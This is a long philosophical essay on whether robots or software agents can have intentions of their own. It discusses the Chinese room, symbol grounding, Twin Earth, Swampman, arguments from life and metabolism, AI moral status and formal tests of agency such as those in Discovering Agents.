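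Fodor later changed his answer to Searle. In 1991 he held that a system runs a program only if each symbol is the immediate cause of its effect, with no person in between. Searle in the room would then not be running the program that a Chinese speaker's brain runs, and the thought experiment would not be evidence about systems that do run it. Searle called this perhaps the most desperate criticism of all, since it implies that a man who sets out to follow the steps of a program is, for that reason, not carrying them out. If Fodor's later view is correct, the man in the robot is also not evidence for or against robot intentions.

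Fodor's 1980 answer is about how a state gets its content, and his 1991 answer is about what it takes to run a program, so neither is specifically about intention. A robot could meet the 1980 condition and have a belief about a charger without intending to reach it.

### Grounding symbols in sensing and acting

Stevan Harnad drew a narrower problem from Searle's room. He asked how the interpretation of a system's symbols could be "intrinsic to the system, rather than just parasitic on the meanings in our heads" (quoted in *An Essay concerning machine understanding*, 2024). *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) retells his example of a system that knows no language and has to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. It can look up any string of characters, but it finds only more characters.

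His solution, which *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) summarises, starts with iconic representations, which resemble the system's sensory input closely enough for it to tell how similar two inputs are. The system then needs categorical representations, which keep only the features that members of a category share. Harnad expected neural networks to learn these. A name attached to such a representation becomes an elementary symbol, and the system can combine these symbols into new ones. A robot that had grounded "horse" and "stripes" could learn what a zebra is from a description.

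Harnad's proposal concerns meaning. *How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized in artificial agents* (2015) notes that he was concerned with how symbols refer to physical things and did not specifically aim to explain aboutness in general. A doorbell camera that reliably sorts visitors into cats, dogs and people might have grounded three words, but it doesn't intend to do anything. Harnad came to think that even a robot with grounded symbols could lack the feeling of understanding.

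Robots of the kind that Brooks built may also be unable to ground general terms. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) reports an argument by Taddeo and Floridi that such robots train on individual instances and learn to recognise those. A robot might acquire something like a proper name for its charger this way, but not the general term "charger".

An agent can also have an intention about messages without understanding what they mean. The New Statesman (2024) retells a story in which an octopus answers a person's text messages by predicting what usually comes next. This works until the person is chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus doesn't understand the messages, but a real octopus could still intend to keep the exchange going.

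In *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems*, Müller (2009) argues that grounding already requires intention. A person's use of the word "gold" is causally connected to the metal, but also to jewellers' shops, chemistry textbooks and undetected fake gold, and none of these connections stands out as the one that determines what the word refers to. Drawing on Hilary Putnam's later work, Müller thinks that speakers determine this by wanting to refer to that particular metal. A computer that starts with meaningless symbols wants nothing, so he thinks it can't begin to ground them. He adds that Searle made the task too easy for the machine, because Searle in the room wants to learn Chinese and knows that it is a language, and a computer has neither advantage.

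The same difficulty arises for robots that learn to communicate. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) discusses a robot whose aim is "communicative success" and objects that the programmers, rather than the robot, set the standard of success.

If Müller is right, nobody can explain a robot's intentions by first grounding its symbols, because the explanation would be circular. He suspects that what's missing is desire and that desire isn't computational. But animals with desires evolved from things that had none, so a process without desires must be able to produce them. Müller can accept this, since he thinks that minds may be partly non-computational and that a body may help to explain how they acquire meaning. His argument would still face a problem if something other than an intention could single out one cause among many, as a system's history can according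 to some theories.

### Same inside, different past

In 1975 Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps has a different chemical composition, abbreviated XYZ. In 1750, before anyone on either planet knew the chemistry, a man on Earth and his double on Twin Earth could have been alike in everything that mattered to their thinking. Yet the first man's word "water" referred to H₂O, and his double's referred to XYZ. Putnam concluded that what is in a speaker's head doesn't determine what his words mean.

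Other philosophers extended the idea from words to thoughts. If both men are thirsty, one intends to drink water and the other intends to drink XYZ. The environment affects what they intend, just as it affected what counted as a mistake for the coin detector in Panama. But each man does intend something. Twin Earth therefore supports a relational account of what intentions are about, but leaves open whether having an intention at all consists in a relation to the environment.

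In Donald Davidson's Swampman thought experiment (1987), lightning strikes a swamp and destroys Davidson, while by coincidence a dead tree turns into an exact physical copy of him. The copy walks home, greets Davidson's friends and seems to write philosophy. Davidson held that it doesn't recognise anyone, because it has never met them, and that it means nothing by its words and has no thoughts. Ruth Millikan (1984) had already held that such an accidental double might be conscious but would have no beliefs, intentions or hopes.

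Millikan's reason was that a thing's function depends on its ancestry. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts pumped blood and so helped animals survive and reproduce. Signals get their content in a related way. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. Diving helped past beavers when danger was nearby, so the slap means danger even when the beaver is mistaken.

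Fred Dretske relied more on learning within a single life. Suppose a rat gets food only when it presses a lever while a tone is sounding. Some state of its brain already occurs when the tone sounds. Through learning, this state comes to cause the pressing because it occurs with the tone. From then on, the state has the function of indicating the tone, and it can perform that function badly. Dretske gave a similar account of desire, on which wanting food is, roughly, being in a state that allows food to reinforce behaviour.

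Both theories bear on Müller's problem because they offer a way for aims to arise in something that began without any. The rat's brain state also has causal connections with the loudspeaker and the electricity supply, but learning gave it control of the lever because of its connection with the tone. No one had to intend that connection. Critics doubt that history always picks out a single cause. Explaining how a brain state comes to be about a tone also falls far short of explaining a plan for next year.

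### A new robot and a copied one

Suppose someone switches on a robot for the first time. Its engineer wrote the instruction to seek the charger when the battery is low. The robot drives around a chair and docks.

For Dretske, the low-battery signal controls the wheels because the engineer knew what the signal indicated. The robot has not yet learned anything, so the signal controls the wheels for her reasons. If the robot later learns by trial and error that the charger near the window is often blocked in the morning, it will have something more like its own reason for going elsewhere. On this view, a robot can acquire intentions through experience. But the robot could move in exactly the same way on its first day and its hundredth, and it may seem strange to say that it was trying to reach the charger only on the hundredth. Dretske would probably have accepted this, since he treated instincts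 in much the same way.

Millikan's theory is kinder to new arrivals. A newborn animal already has instincts with functions, thanks to its ancestors. A new robot could be in a similar position if its controller descends from earlier ones that engineers kept and copied because they reached their chargers. One could object that the engineers' purposes did the selecting. But breeders selected sheepdogs, and it doesn't follow that a sheepdog's desire to round up sheep is really the breeder's. (The sheepdog's ancestors did hunt for themselves before any breeder came along, and the robot's had no such life.)

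Now suppose the engineer copies everything stored in an experienced robot into a second robot with an identical body. Unlike Swampman, the second robot resembles its original because someone copied it. On Millikan's theory, functions can pass from an original to a copy. The case is harder for Dretske, who emphasizes an individual's own learning. The second robot has learned nothing itself, but its states control its wheels because of what the first robot learned.

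A true counterpart to Swampman would be a new robot whose memory had been filled with exactly the same contents by a freak factory fault. In the same room, this robot would find the charger, steer around the chair and try again if it missed. Davidson's verdict seems right about its memory, because the robot has never been in the room before and so can't be remembering where anything is. But it is much harder to believe that the copied robot is trying to reach the charger and the accidental one isn't, since the two are the same inside and get the same feedback from the room. Perhaps trying to do something depends less on having the right past than remembering does.

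People who accept the relational claim can disagree about whether the accidental robot is trying to do anything. Those who require a long history of interaction must deny that it is, while those who require only present interaction and suitable organisation can accept that it is.

Neither version requires a body. The engineer could copy the experienced robot's controller onto a desktop computer, and its history would go with it, just as it did to the second robot. Coelho Mollo and Millière extend the historical approach to language models. They argue that some models trained only on text have the causal and historical relations to the world that reference requires, especially after training that uses human feedback on their answers. On their view, embodiment is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. They do not claim that these models understand anything or have mental states, so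 their argument is about content and leaves open whether the models have intentions.

### A simulated room and a brain in a vat

Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, a program from 1968, acted in a small simulated world of blocks, cones and balls. If someone typed an instruction to pick up a big red block, the program moved the virtual block, and it could work out where a block was after a move. Searle said his argument also applied to SHRDLU. Its word "block" connected with something in its world only because of hand-written rules.

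A fairer test would use a detailed simulated house in which a controller has learned, over thousands of attempts, to bring a simulated robot to its charger. As in the engineer's simulated room, the controller's commands affect its later inputs, but this controller also has a history of success and failure, and lacks only a physical body.

The controller in the simulated house is a running program rather than a model of one, and it changes the state of the computer that maintains the house. The simulated charger charges no battery, just as, in the comparison that *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* uses, a model of lactation produces no milk. The controller would therefore fail every time if it were trying to charge a physical battery, but it often succeeds if it is trying to bring the simulated robot to the simulated charger. The lack of a physical battery limits what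 the controller could intend, but doesn't show that it intends nothing.

In Putnam's brain in a vat thought experiment (1981), a brain has no contact with the outside world, and a computer supplies its nerves with the signals of a virtual one. Putnam argued that the brain's word "vat" wouldn't refer to vats, so it couldn't wonder whether it was a brain in a vat. By the same reasoning, its plan to pick an apple isn't about an apple, though it might be about whatever in the computer produces its apple experiences. Still, the brain seems to intend something, because it deliberates, settles on a plan and adjusts when the virtual branch turns out to be too high.

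Compare it with a woman whose brain somebody moved to a vat last night. This morning, unaware of the move, she decides to phone her sister. Because of her past, her plan is about her actual sister, and it will fail even if she seems to hear a familiar voice. The two brains could be in the same state and receive the same signals, yet their intentions would differ in content, as on Twin Earth.

If intentions required a body, neither brain would have any. The vat could count as a substitute body, since it keeps the brain alive and responds to its signals as limbs would. But the computer that maintains the simulated house responds to the controller in the same way, so it might count as a substitute body too. Another view is that the brains have intentions because they are alive, but this would exclude both the simulated robot and the physical one.

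The brain-in-a-vat thought experiment doesn't show that the program in the simulated house has intentions. Replacing the brain with a program changes what is inside the system, and many people, certainly including Searle, would then change their verdict.

### How far to trust the verdicts

Ned Block objected early on that Searle's argument depends on intuitions that certain things don't think, and such intuitions can be wrong. Paul and Patricia Churchland compared the Chinese room with a dark room in which a man waves a magnet. He sees no light and concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. He is wrong, because he can't wave the magnet nearly fast enough to produce visible light. Steven Pinker mentioned a science fiction story in which aliens discover that human heads are full of meat and refuse to believe that humans think.

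David Cole reversed the Chinese room by imagining that each of his own neurons is conscious. If the neurons all thought only in Chinese, they might find it absurd that together they produce someone who understands only English. Paul Thagard suggested that every thought experiment in philosophy has an equal and opposite one.

The computer scientist John McCarthy had written that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs. Searle replied in his original article that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, that the study of the mind starts from facts like this one, and that a theory is false if it denies them. Others think a theory should be accepted for what it explains, even if it contradicts some ordinary judgements. Millikan defended her verdict on accidental doubles along these lines. She was offering a theory of what beliefs and intentions are, as a biologist might offer a theory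 of what hearts are, and didn't think people's reactions to freak cases could refute it.

Some of these verdicts are shakier than others. It is hard to doubt that a man who doesn't know about the robot's arm has no intention of moving it. The Twin Earth verdict is also fairly secure, because it draws on how people use words such as "water" and "gold", which they know a good deal about. The verdict on Swampman is shakier, because nobody has any practice in judging such cases.

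Of these cases, Twin Earth and the two brains in vats best support the relational claim, but only for what an intention is about. The accidental robot gives some support to the view that present interaction matters to whether a system is trying to do something. However, the robot also has a suitably organised controller, so the case can't show that interaction alone is enough.

The robot reply is the only one of these cases that seems to favour the contrast claim, but it changes two things at once. Schank's program received a story and printed answers, and nothing it printed affected what happened in the restaurant. Putting the program in a robot gives it a body and lets its outputs change its inputs. Someone who feels the robot might understand hamburgers could be responding to either change. The simulated house makes only the second change, so anyone who is as willing to attribute intentions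 there as in the robot has no reason to insist on a body.

Searle's remark about the man inside the robot also makes such reactions hard to rely on. He predicted that people would stop attributing mental states to the robot once they learned how it works. The robot's dealings with the world would not have changed, so either those dealings were never enough or people had been judging the robot by what they assumed was inside it.

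## Arguments that a robot would still have no intentions of its own

Some critics grant that the robot has everything the playback on the desktop computer lacks, but still deny that it intends to reach the charger. They may argue that the aim was its designer's, that the robot can't think of itself as "I", or that nothing matters to it because it isn't alive. Any of these reasons would count against the robot, but it might count just as much against a software agent, in which case the robot's body would make no difference.

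### The designer's aims

The Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity got their destinations from mission control and worked out the routes themselves. According to Berkich, the rovers built maps of the ground and compared possible paths by their slopes and obstacles. A sceptic will say that only the engineers were original agents, because they acted on intentions they had formed, and that the rovers' agency derived from theirs.

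The fact that someone else gave a rover its aim can't be enough to show that the rover has no intentions of its own. A courier delivers a parcel because the sender wants it to arrive, but the courier also intends to deliver it. An envelope serves the sender's purpose too but intends nothing, so the sceptic has to explain why a rover is more like the envelope than the courier.

A robot might have no intentions of its own because its designer has already settled everything it does. Berkich describes a wind-up toy car with a set of notched plastic disks. As a disk turned, its notches moved a lever that steered the car, so whoever cut the notches had chosen the route. Many machines are not like this. Berkich imagines giving the car an echo-locator and a disk that gains new notches when the car meets an obstacle. Alternatively, the car could have a goal and change the notches according to whether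 it is getting closer. It might also start with many disks, throw out those that leave it stuck and use the others as templates for new ones. Its engineer might then be unable to say which way it will turn, or why. Similarly, a rover may pass to the left of a particular rock without anyone on Earth having decided that it should.

A sceptic can accept that a robot chooses how to pursue a goal and still object that people set the goal. A rover may choose its own path to a destination that mission control picked. Similarly, a robot that learns by trial and error learns to do whatever its engineers reward.

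Biggs (2018), in *Non-human intention and meaning-making*, accepts that adaptive robots usually change their means but not their overall aim. He still thinks it makes sense to speak of their intentions, since people also tend to keep a goal and change their plans for reaching it. He applies the concept of intention to anything that acts purposively to meet an objective, even one set by a program. He calls intention an environmental by-product of agency, rather than an inner power that people have and machines lack.

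Biggs compares robots to children. Parents are responsible for what a child does only until the child reaches a certain age. A social robot also begins with strict instructions, but if it works among people for long enough, it will make decisions by standards that no programmer gave it. Biggs concludes that the robot is responsible for these decisions and that the programmer is innocent, "or at best merely an accomplice". But responsibility and intention don't always go together. A dog that steals a sausage intends to take it, but nobody holds the dog morally responsible. A programmer may also be innocent because what happened was an accident that nobody intended.

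Biggs also wavers about simpler machines. At one point he says that machines that mindlessly carry out direct instructions have no intentions in any meaningful sense, but he later allows any programmed objective to count as an intention. That would mean a washing machine intends to rinse the clothes. The stricter view is more plausible, but it means that a machine with a built-in directive must also adapt to have an intention.

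Dennett doubts whether even people have original intentionality, which raises a further difficulty for the sceptic. Nobody decides to find burns painful or sugar pleasant, so the sceptic needs to explain why getting such basic aims from an engineer is worse than getting them from evolution. Critics who appeal to life have an answer, but pointing out that a robot was designed is not enough.

Even if the objection succeeds, it doesn't favour robots over software, because people design both. The difference between robots and computers disappears if designed things can have only derived intentions. If learning can make an aim a system's own, what matters is whether the system has learned its aims, and a controller that learned in a simulated house could have aims of its own just as a robot that learned in a real one could. Biggs counts a piece of software, Google's search engine, among his robots.

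### Thinking "I shall"

Lynne Rudder Baker, an American philosopher, argued in 1981 that computers can't act. Her argument would apply to any machine, however good its sensors. Berkich sets it out in four steps:

1. To be an agent, a thing must be able to form intentions.
2. To form intentions, it must have an irreducible first-person perspective.
3. Machines lack such a perspective.
4. Therefore machines are not agents.

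Baker wanted to show that computers can't act, not merely that they don't yet, so Berkich strengthens her third premise to say that machines necessarily lack a first-person perspective.

Baker took the first premise to be almost self-evident. She based the second on Hector-Neri Castañeda's account of intention as a disposition to think, with endorsement, a thought such as "I shall do A". No description can replace the "I" in that thought. Oedipus's demand that someone find the killer of Laius makes sense because he doesn't know that he is the killer. Similarly, suppose a robot's memory contains the sentence "Robot 12 shall go to the charger". Unless the robot somehow takes Robot 12 to be itself, the sentence gives it no reason to move. Baker added that only someone who can refer to herself in this way can think of her thoughts as her own, and that this requires self-consciousness.

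Baker's third premise depends on her view that a programmed machine can only apply rules to separate pieces of input. It could acquire any number of facts about Robot 12, down to the wear on its tyres, but no amount of such third-person information compels the conclusion "and that is me". If machines can't draw this conclusion, Baker argued, they can't lie, make promises, bear malice or even try to avoid mistakes, since all of these require intentions.

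Berkich accepts that it would be "daft" for a roboticist to claim, at this point, that her robot is conscious in the sense that there is something it is like to be it, but he argues that forming an intention takes less than Baker supposed. Davidson's account of acting with an intention requires the agent to believe that by doing one thing it will do another, and one can understand this belief in two ways. On the *de dicto* reading, the agent believes "By turning left, I will reach the charger". On the *de re* reading, it believes of a certain thing, which is in fact itself, that this thing will reach the charger by turning left. Berkich holds that the *de re* belief requires the system to represent itself but not to be self-conscious.

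As it stands, this seems too weak. Oedipus believes, of the man who killed Laius, that this man should be found and punished. Oedipus is that man, but the belief doesn't affect him as "I should be punished" would. Suppose a warehouse robot has a map with twenty dots, one for each robot. A belief about one of the dots will help the robot steer only if its controller moves that dot when the robot's wheels turn, and turns the wheels when the dot is in the wrong place. A dot with this role does much of what Baker wanted from "I", and an engineer could provide it.

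In *Understanding Sophia?*, Fuchs (2022) mentions a four-legged robot that lost a leg and used a model of its own body to find a new way of walking. He denies that the robot was aware of itself, because it would already have needed some self-awareness to recognise itself in the model. Berkich could agree and still say that the robot was trying to walk.

Berkich also argues from speed. If Thog the caveman had to think "I shall climb this tree" before escaping from a sabre-toothed tiger, the delay would very likely kill him. This argument is less convincing because, on Castañeda's account, an intention is a disposition, so Thog could be disposed to think the thought without stopping to think it.

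In later work, Baker required less for agency. She distinguished a robust first-person perspective, which only persons have, from a rudimentary one, which infants and other animals also have. A dog that wants a bone it has buried digs where it takes the bone to be. It reasons from its own point of view without a concept of itself, and Baker counted it as a minimal agent. She also denied that artefacts are deficient just because someone made them for a purpose, and thought the line between artefacts and natural objects was blurring. Her examples included programs that mutate and reproduce, and rats that researchers steer with electrodes.

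Berkich suggests extending the rudimentary perspective to machines. He recognises that a sceptic who kept Baker's early view of programming would refuse, so he insists that machines can get information that no programmer supplied, through sensing and learning. Even so, he credits the Mars rovers only with forming intentions "of the crudest sort" and grants that someone still has to show that computation can produce beliefs and desires.

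Baker's original argument applies equally to robots and computers, since people program both. Her later view might restore some of the difference between them. "Over there" means something only from a particular place. A robot is always somewhere, whereas a spelling checker's location doesn't matter to its work. But a software agent in a simulated room also has a position from which a charger is near or far. This view therefore distinguishes systems by whether they act from a point of view, and their surroundings need not be physical.

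### Acting without a mind

Searle held that when someone raises an arm, an intention causes the movement, and that this distinguishes raising an arm from the arm merely going up. Hauser (1994), in *Acting, Intending, and Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that people draw the same distinction for robots. A robot raises its arm when it reaches for a light switch, but not when a technician lifts the arm to check its alignment or a short circuit makes it go up. So either the robot has an intention when it reaches for the switch, or something other than intention distinguishes acts from mere movements. Hauser concluded that robots act, whichever is true.

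He acknowledges that action in a weak sense requires no aim, as when the wind uproots a tree, but he claims that a robot can act with an aim. If the robot flips the switch to turn on the light and this alerts a prowler, then in his view turning on the light is its aim and alerting the prowler is a side effect, as they would be for a person.

Hauser makes the same claim for his desktop computer. When he prints a document, the computer initialises the printer, which is to the east, and so sends electric signals east. If he moved the printer to the west, the computer would still initialise it, so sending signals east is not its aim. In his view, such machines lack only deliberate action, the kind that carries full legal and moral responsibility. Animals and children also lack it, and nobody concludes from this that they have no minds.

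The philosopher Keith Gunderson replied that these machines do act but lack the mental properties that their acts suggest. Because people are convinced that the machines aren't conscious, he took their performances to show that acts can occur without a mind. Hauser answered that the performances are good evidence of mental properties unless something outweighs that evidence, and that considerations about consciousness are too weak to do so.

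Gunderson's position is coherent, and people already think this way about simpler things. A dammed stream may find another way downhill, much as the computer still initialises the printer after the move, but nobody infers that the stream wants to reach the sea. Hauser replies that a stream behaves much less like a creature with aims than a computer or robot does. That seems right, but it makes the evidence a matter of degree, and he doesn't say how much would be enough. The conviction that a machine isn't conscious is relevant only if intention requires consciousness. Fuchs thinks it does, and Berkich tries to avoid the requirement.

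Nothing in this exchange favours robots over computers, because the computer on Hauser's desk passes the same test as the robot with an arm. Hauser also says that a computer's aims depend on its internal states, such as which program it is running, which fits poorly with the relational claim. But his test compares what the computer does when the printer is in one place with what it does when the printer is in another. In the playback, moving the charger would change nothing, although the program is the same as the robot's.

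### Machines and organisms

Some of the firmest opponents of robot minds agree that meaning is a relation to an environment. In *The Theory of Meaning* (English translation 1982), the biologist Jakob von Uexküll (1864–1944) described a stone lying in a country road, where it supports people's feet. When he picks it up to throw at a dog, it becomes a missile, though only its relation to him has changed.

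*A stroll through the worlds of robots and animals* (Ziemke and Sharkey, 2001) retells von Uexküll's account of the tick. The tick hangs on a branch until it detects butyric acid from the skin glands of a passing mammal, then lets go. Contact with hair makes it move about, and the warmth of skin makes it bore in to drink blood. Of the hundreds of stimuli from a mammal, only these three have any meaning for the tick. An engineer could give a robot three reflexes of the same kind. Von Uexküll agreed that the tick's responses were reflexes with physical or chemical triggers, but he still thought that the tick, unlike a machine, was a subject.

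He reasoned that organisms and machines come about differently. A watchmaker makes the hands, springs and cogs before putting them together, whereas a newt grows outwards from a single cell. A machine follows rules that belong to people, and only people can change them. An organism contains its own rule, along with the material it needs to repair itself. He concluded that machines act according to plans and that organisms are "acting plans".

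Part of this argument no longer applies to robots that learn, because they can change some of their own rules, but other parts still do. For example, Ziemke discusses robots whose body plans evolved inside a computer. Once engineers had built the bodies from parts, the bodies could no longer organise themselves.

In Maturana and Varela's account of self-producing systems, a living system keeps its own organisation constant. A thermostat keeps only one variable, the temperature, roughly constant, and a robot's activity produces something other than itself, such as a clean floor.

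Ziemke says that designers decide what counts as a robot's success, because a robot fails only by somebody's measure, such as an error score. An animal whose behaviour doesn't suit its surroundings may die, so it can fail whether or not anyone is judging it. This difference would explain why it is worse to get one's basic aims from an engineer than from evolution.

Fuchs thinks feeling connects staying alive with having a mind. An organism has to keep itself in a precarious balance by exchanging matter with its surroundings, and hunger, thirst, pleasure and displeasure reflect how well it is doing. Fuchs thinks nothing in a robotic lawnmower corresponds to hunger, though it may arouse sympathy when it searches in vain for its charging station. The lawnmower has to recharge from time to time, and if it breaks down it only becomes defective rather than dying.

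### Tin-can robots

Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, reuse their earlier phrase "tin-can robotics" for attempts to get real agency from better sensors and more complex behaviour. Engineers make the parts of a tin-can robot and connect them to its controller, whereas an organism sustains even its own control processes. Bishop and Nasuto also imagine a "zombie mouse" that avoids predators and looks for food exactly as a real mouse does, but has no experience and nothing at stake. They consider it no different in kind from a tin-can robot, even though its parts are biological.

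Nasuto and colleagues built a mobile robot whose controller included a network of rat neurons grown on an array of electrodes. The neurons received signals from the robot's sensors, and their activity produced its motor commands. Bishop and Nasuto report that the robot showed no evidence of independent agency, and conclude that living tissue isn't enough without the metabolism of a whole organism. The experiment gives this conclusion little support. The result could also be due to the culture of neurons being far simpler than a rat's brain. And if a zombie mouse could behave exactly like a real one, it is unclear what behaviour would have counted as evidence of agency.

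Some who argue that a robot would have no intentions of its own also draw on Alexander Lerchner's account of what happens inside one. Its sensors turn light or pressure into voltages, a converter turns the voltages into numbers, the controller computes with the numbers, and motors turn the results into force. Since the controller deals only with numbers, they conclude that the robot is, at its core, as cut off from the physical world as the man in Searle's Chinese room.

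But animals also convert stimuli into another form. Von Uexküll himself wrote that an entirely different process takes the place of the stimulus in the nervous system and serves as a sign of it. If such conversion cut a robot's controller off from the world, it would apparently cut brains off too. The argument from life therefore has to depend on metabolism.

Bishop and Nasuto are mainly concerned with consciousness, but they also say that agency requires a system to be invested in its own continued existence. It isn't obvious that intentions depend on this. Being alive is not enough, since an oak maintains itself and presumably intends nothing. Many intentions also have little to do with survival, and some go against it, as when someone on hunger strike intends to keep refusing food. A critic can answer that only a creature with something at stake could have developed intentions, even if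 it later formed some that went against its survival. Fuchs says something similar about shame and guilt, which don't aim at survival but grow out of a person's biological and psychological history. That may be how people came to have such states, but it doesn't show that there is no other way to come to have them.

If the objection from life succeeds, robots are no different from computers with respect to intentions, and Fuchs says explicitly that sensing and moving are not enough. Intentions could still depend on a relation to an environment, but only organisms would have the required relation.

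### Machines with something to lose

Some researchers accept that an agent needs something at stake and think engineers could supply it. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, begin with reinforcement learning, in which AI systems learn from rewards. A reinforcement learning agent has sensors, a policy that selects an action for each observation, and actuators that carry the action out. A simulated environment usually leaves most of these parts unchanged. For example, an agent that falls off a simulated cliff can start again with its eyes and legs intact.

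Christov-Moore and colleagues set two conditions for embodiment, which they name after ideas of Heidegger's. The first, being-in-the-world, is that the agent's sensors, policy and actuators are part of the environment, so that events there can change how it senses, decides and moves. The second, being-towards-death, is that the agent tends to drift towards terminal states unless it acts to prevent this. In a terminal state, the agent's actions have no effect and it cannot be reset. They call an agent vulnerable to the extent that changes to its own parts threaten its ability to avoid such states.

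As built, the charger robot hardly meets these conditions, because someone can plug it in the next day if its battery runs out. It would come closer if a low battery blurred its camera and a flat one erased its controller.

According to one proposal, an agent in this position would need a drive to maintain itself and keep its options open. Over long periods, this could also lead it to protect other agents on which it depended. These are predictions, and the proposal includes a framework for examining them. They concern flexible learning and care for others, not specifically intention.

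Under this proposal, a robot's aims may still come from its designer. If engineers reward a robot for staying in working order, they have given it one more aim. The case for intentions of its own would be stronger if the robot came from a population in which those that happened to maintain themselves lasted longer and later robots were modelled on them, because nobody would have chosen self-maintenance as a goal. Bishop and Nasuto would still object that the robots didn't produce their own parts.

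On this account, embodiment comes in degrees. Christov-Moore and colleagues say that ordinary simulated agents are already embodied in a formal sense, because states of the environment that affect the reward also change the agents' policies. A simulated agent that needed some resource to keep its eyesight would be more embodied, and living organisms are the most embodied. A physical robot has one advantage over a simulated agent, because rust, dust and falling shelves can damage it in ways that nobody foresaw, whereas a simulated agent is usually exposed only to what someone has included in the simulation.

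Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023), in *Glamour muscles*, think embodiment should mean taking part in making and maintaining one's own body, rather than having a body and moving it around. A robot selects movements and a language model selects words, but in both cases designers have decided what counts as an input and what the machine can do. A robot with light sensors won't turn them into smoke detectors. Organisms do take part in making and maintaining their bodies, and in this way living things have acquired senses that nobody planned.

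Some critics add that being fragile isn't enough to give a robot intentions of its own, since soufflés deteriorate too and have none. A phone can send increasingly urgent reminders to charge it, but running out of power doesn't matter to the phone, which will work just as well if someone charges it tomorrow.

Those who think robots can have intentions take their best example of a machine that acquired a sense from the cyberneticist Gordon Pask, who published the work around 1960. Pask grew metal circuits in a chemical solution and supplied energy only to the growth of circuits that showed a desired sensitivity. Some circuits became sensitive to sound, although nobody had designed a component to detect it. However, Pask still decided which sensitivity to reward.

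Beaulieu and Kriegman conclude that a program unable to move through space might, "under the right conditions", be more embodied than a robot that walks and talks. They don't describe such a program, but an example might be one that had to obtain its own computing power and replace its own failing parts, and that would disappear for good if it stopped. If they are right, the important difference is whether a machine helps maintain itself, and a robot doesn't do that just by moving around.

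### Moral status

These disputes also affect whether a machine could have moral status, meaning that people would owe it some consideration for its own sake. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Long, Sebo and colleagues argued that a sufficiently robust form of agency might give an AI system moral status, as consciousness might. Butlin, Long and colleagues had earlier listed agency and embodiment among the indicators of consciousness in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023). By embodiment they meant, roughly, that a system models how its outputs affect its inputs and uses the model in perception or control, which a software agent could do. Fuchs would not accept such indicators as evidence of consciousness in anything that isn't alive. Biggs's broad account of intention seems to apply even to a search engine, which hardly anyone thinks people can wrong. If intention requires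 so little, having intentions can't be enough for moral status.

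## Mathematical tests for goals and intentions

Exact terms make it easier to judge how much an account of intention requires. Computer scientists have proposed definitions of embodiment, agency, goal-directedness and intention that refer mainly to how a system responds to its surroundings and affects them. A defender of the relational claim can treat each definition as a possible account of the relation that intention requires, then check which machines meet it.

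### Mutual perturbation

The weakest candidate is structural coupling as Quick and Dautenhahn define it, in which system and environment can each disturb the other's state. To put this in symbols, let x be the present state of the system and e that of the environment, and let the functions f and g give their respective next states. Two conditions must then hold whenever both exist:

- f(x, e) ≠ f(x, e′) for some states e and e′ of the environment;
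- g(x, e) ≠ g(x′, e) for some states x and x′ of the system.

The granite outcrop in the wind meets both conditions. So does the desktop computer running the playback, because the warmth of the room affects its fan and the fan warms the room. Ziemke quotes Riegler's complaint that every system is coupled with its environment in one sense or another.

Coupling therefore can't explain why the robot seems to be trying to reach its charger while the playback doesn't, because the definition covers any influence at all. A goal also seems to require that what the system does to its surroundings tends to bring about one outcome rather than others, and not by accident.

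### A corridor with five cells

An invented example makes it easier to compare the stronger tests. A robot starts in cell 3 of a row of five, and a charger is equally likely to be in any cell. The robot decides once how many steps to take, up to two in either direction, and then stops.

One robot follows a fixed routine of two steps right. It always ends in cell 5, so it stops at the charger 1 time in 5. A second robot has a sensor that detects the charger's cell and a controller that moves the robot the matching number of steps, so it stops at the charger 5 times in 5.

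Now an engineer records the sensor's signal while the charger is in cell 5, and feeds the controller this recording on every later run. The motors still work, but the robot goes to cell 5 wherever the charger is, so its success rate falls from 5 in 5 to 1 in 5. Its code and hardware are unchanged, and the only difference is that the controller's input no longer depends on where the charger is.

But a high success rate doesn't show that a system has a goal. If people always left the charger in cell 5, the fixed routine would succeed every time too.

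### Adapting to different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an agent is a system that would change its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, if its actions had different effects. The paper contrasts agents with a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock is not an agent because it would be no different if the pipe were wider.

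The main example is a mouse on ice that can go left or right. It slides the wrong way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If the ice changes so that the mouse slides the wrong way with probability 0.75, choosing left gets it the cheese with probability 0.7, and a mouse that has learned about the change will choose left.

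To state the test in symbols, let R be the rule behind a decision D, and let M be the mechanism behind some other variable W, meaning the way in which W depends on its causes. W might be whether the mouse gets the cheese. The basic condition is that, for some mechanisms m and m′,

P(R | do(M = m)) ≠ P(R | do(M = m′)),

with all the other mechanisms held fixed. The "do" means that an experimenter sets the mechanism and doesn't just observe it. Two further conditions make W a goal and D a decision. The rule must still respond to M when W has no further effects, which shows that W matters for its own sake. And the rule must stop responding when D has no effects, which shows that the system was responding because of what its decision could bring about.

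In the corridor, an engineer can change the effects of the robot's actions by crossing the wires to its motors, so that a command to go right moves it left. The fixed routine still commands two steps right and ends in cell 1. The sensor-guided controller doesn't adapt either. If the charger is in cell 5, it also goes to cell 1, and it succeeds only when the charger is in cell 3 and it doesn't need to move. Its success rate falls to 1 in 5, and neither robot is an agent by this test.

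Kenton and colleagues accept that a thermostat whose heater has started to cool the room is also not an agent, and neither are most systems trained by reinforcement learning once their training is over. But they add that designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. In their view, simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

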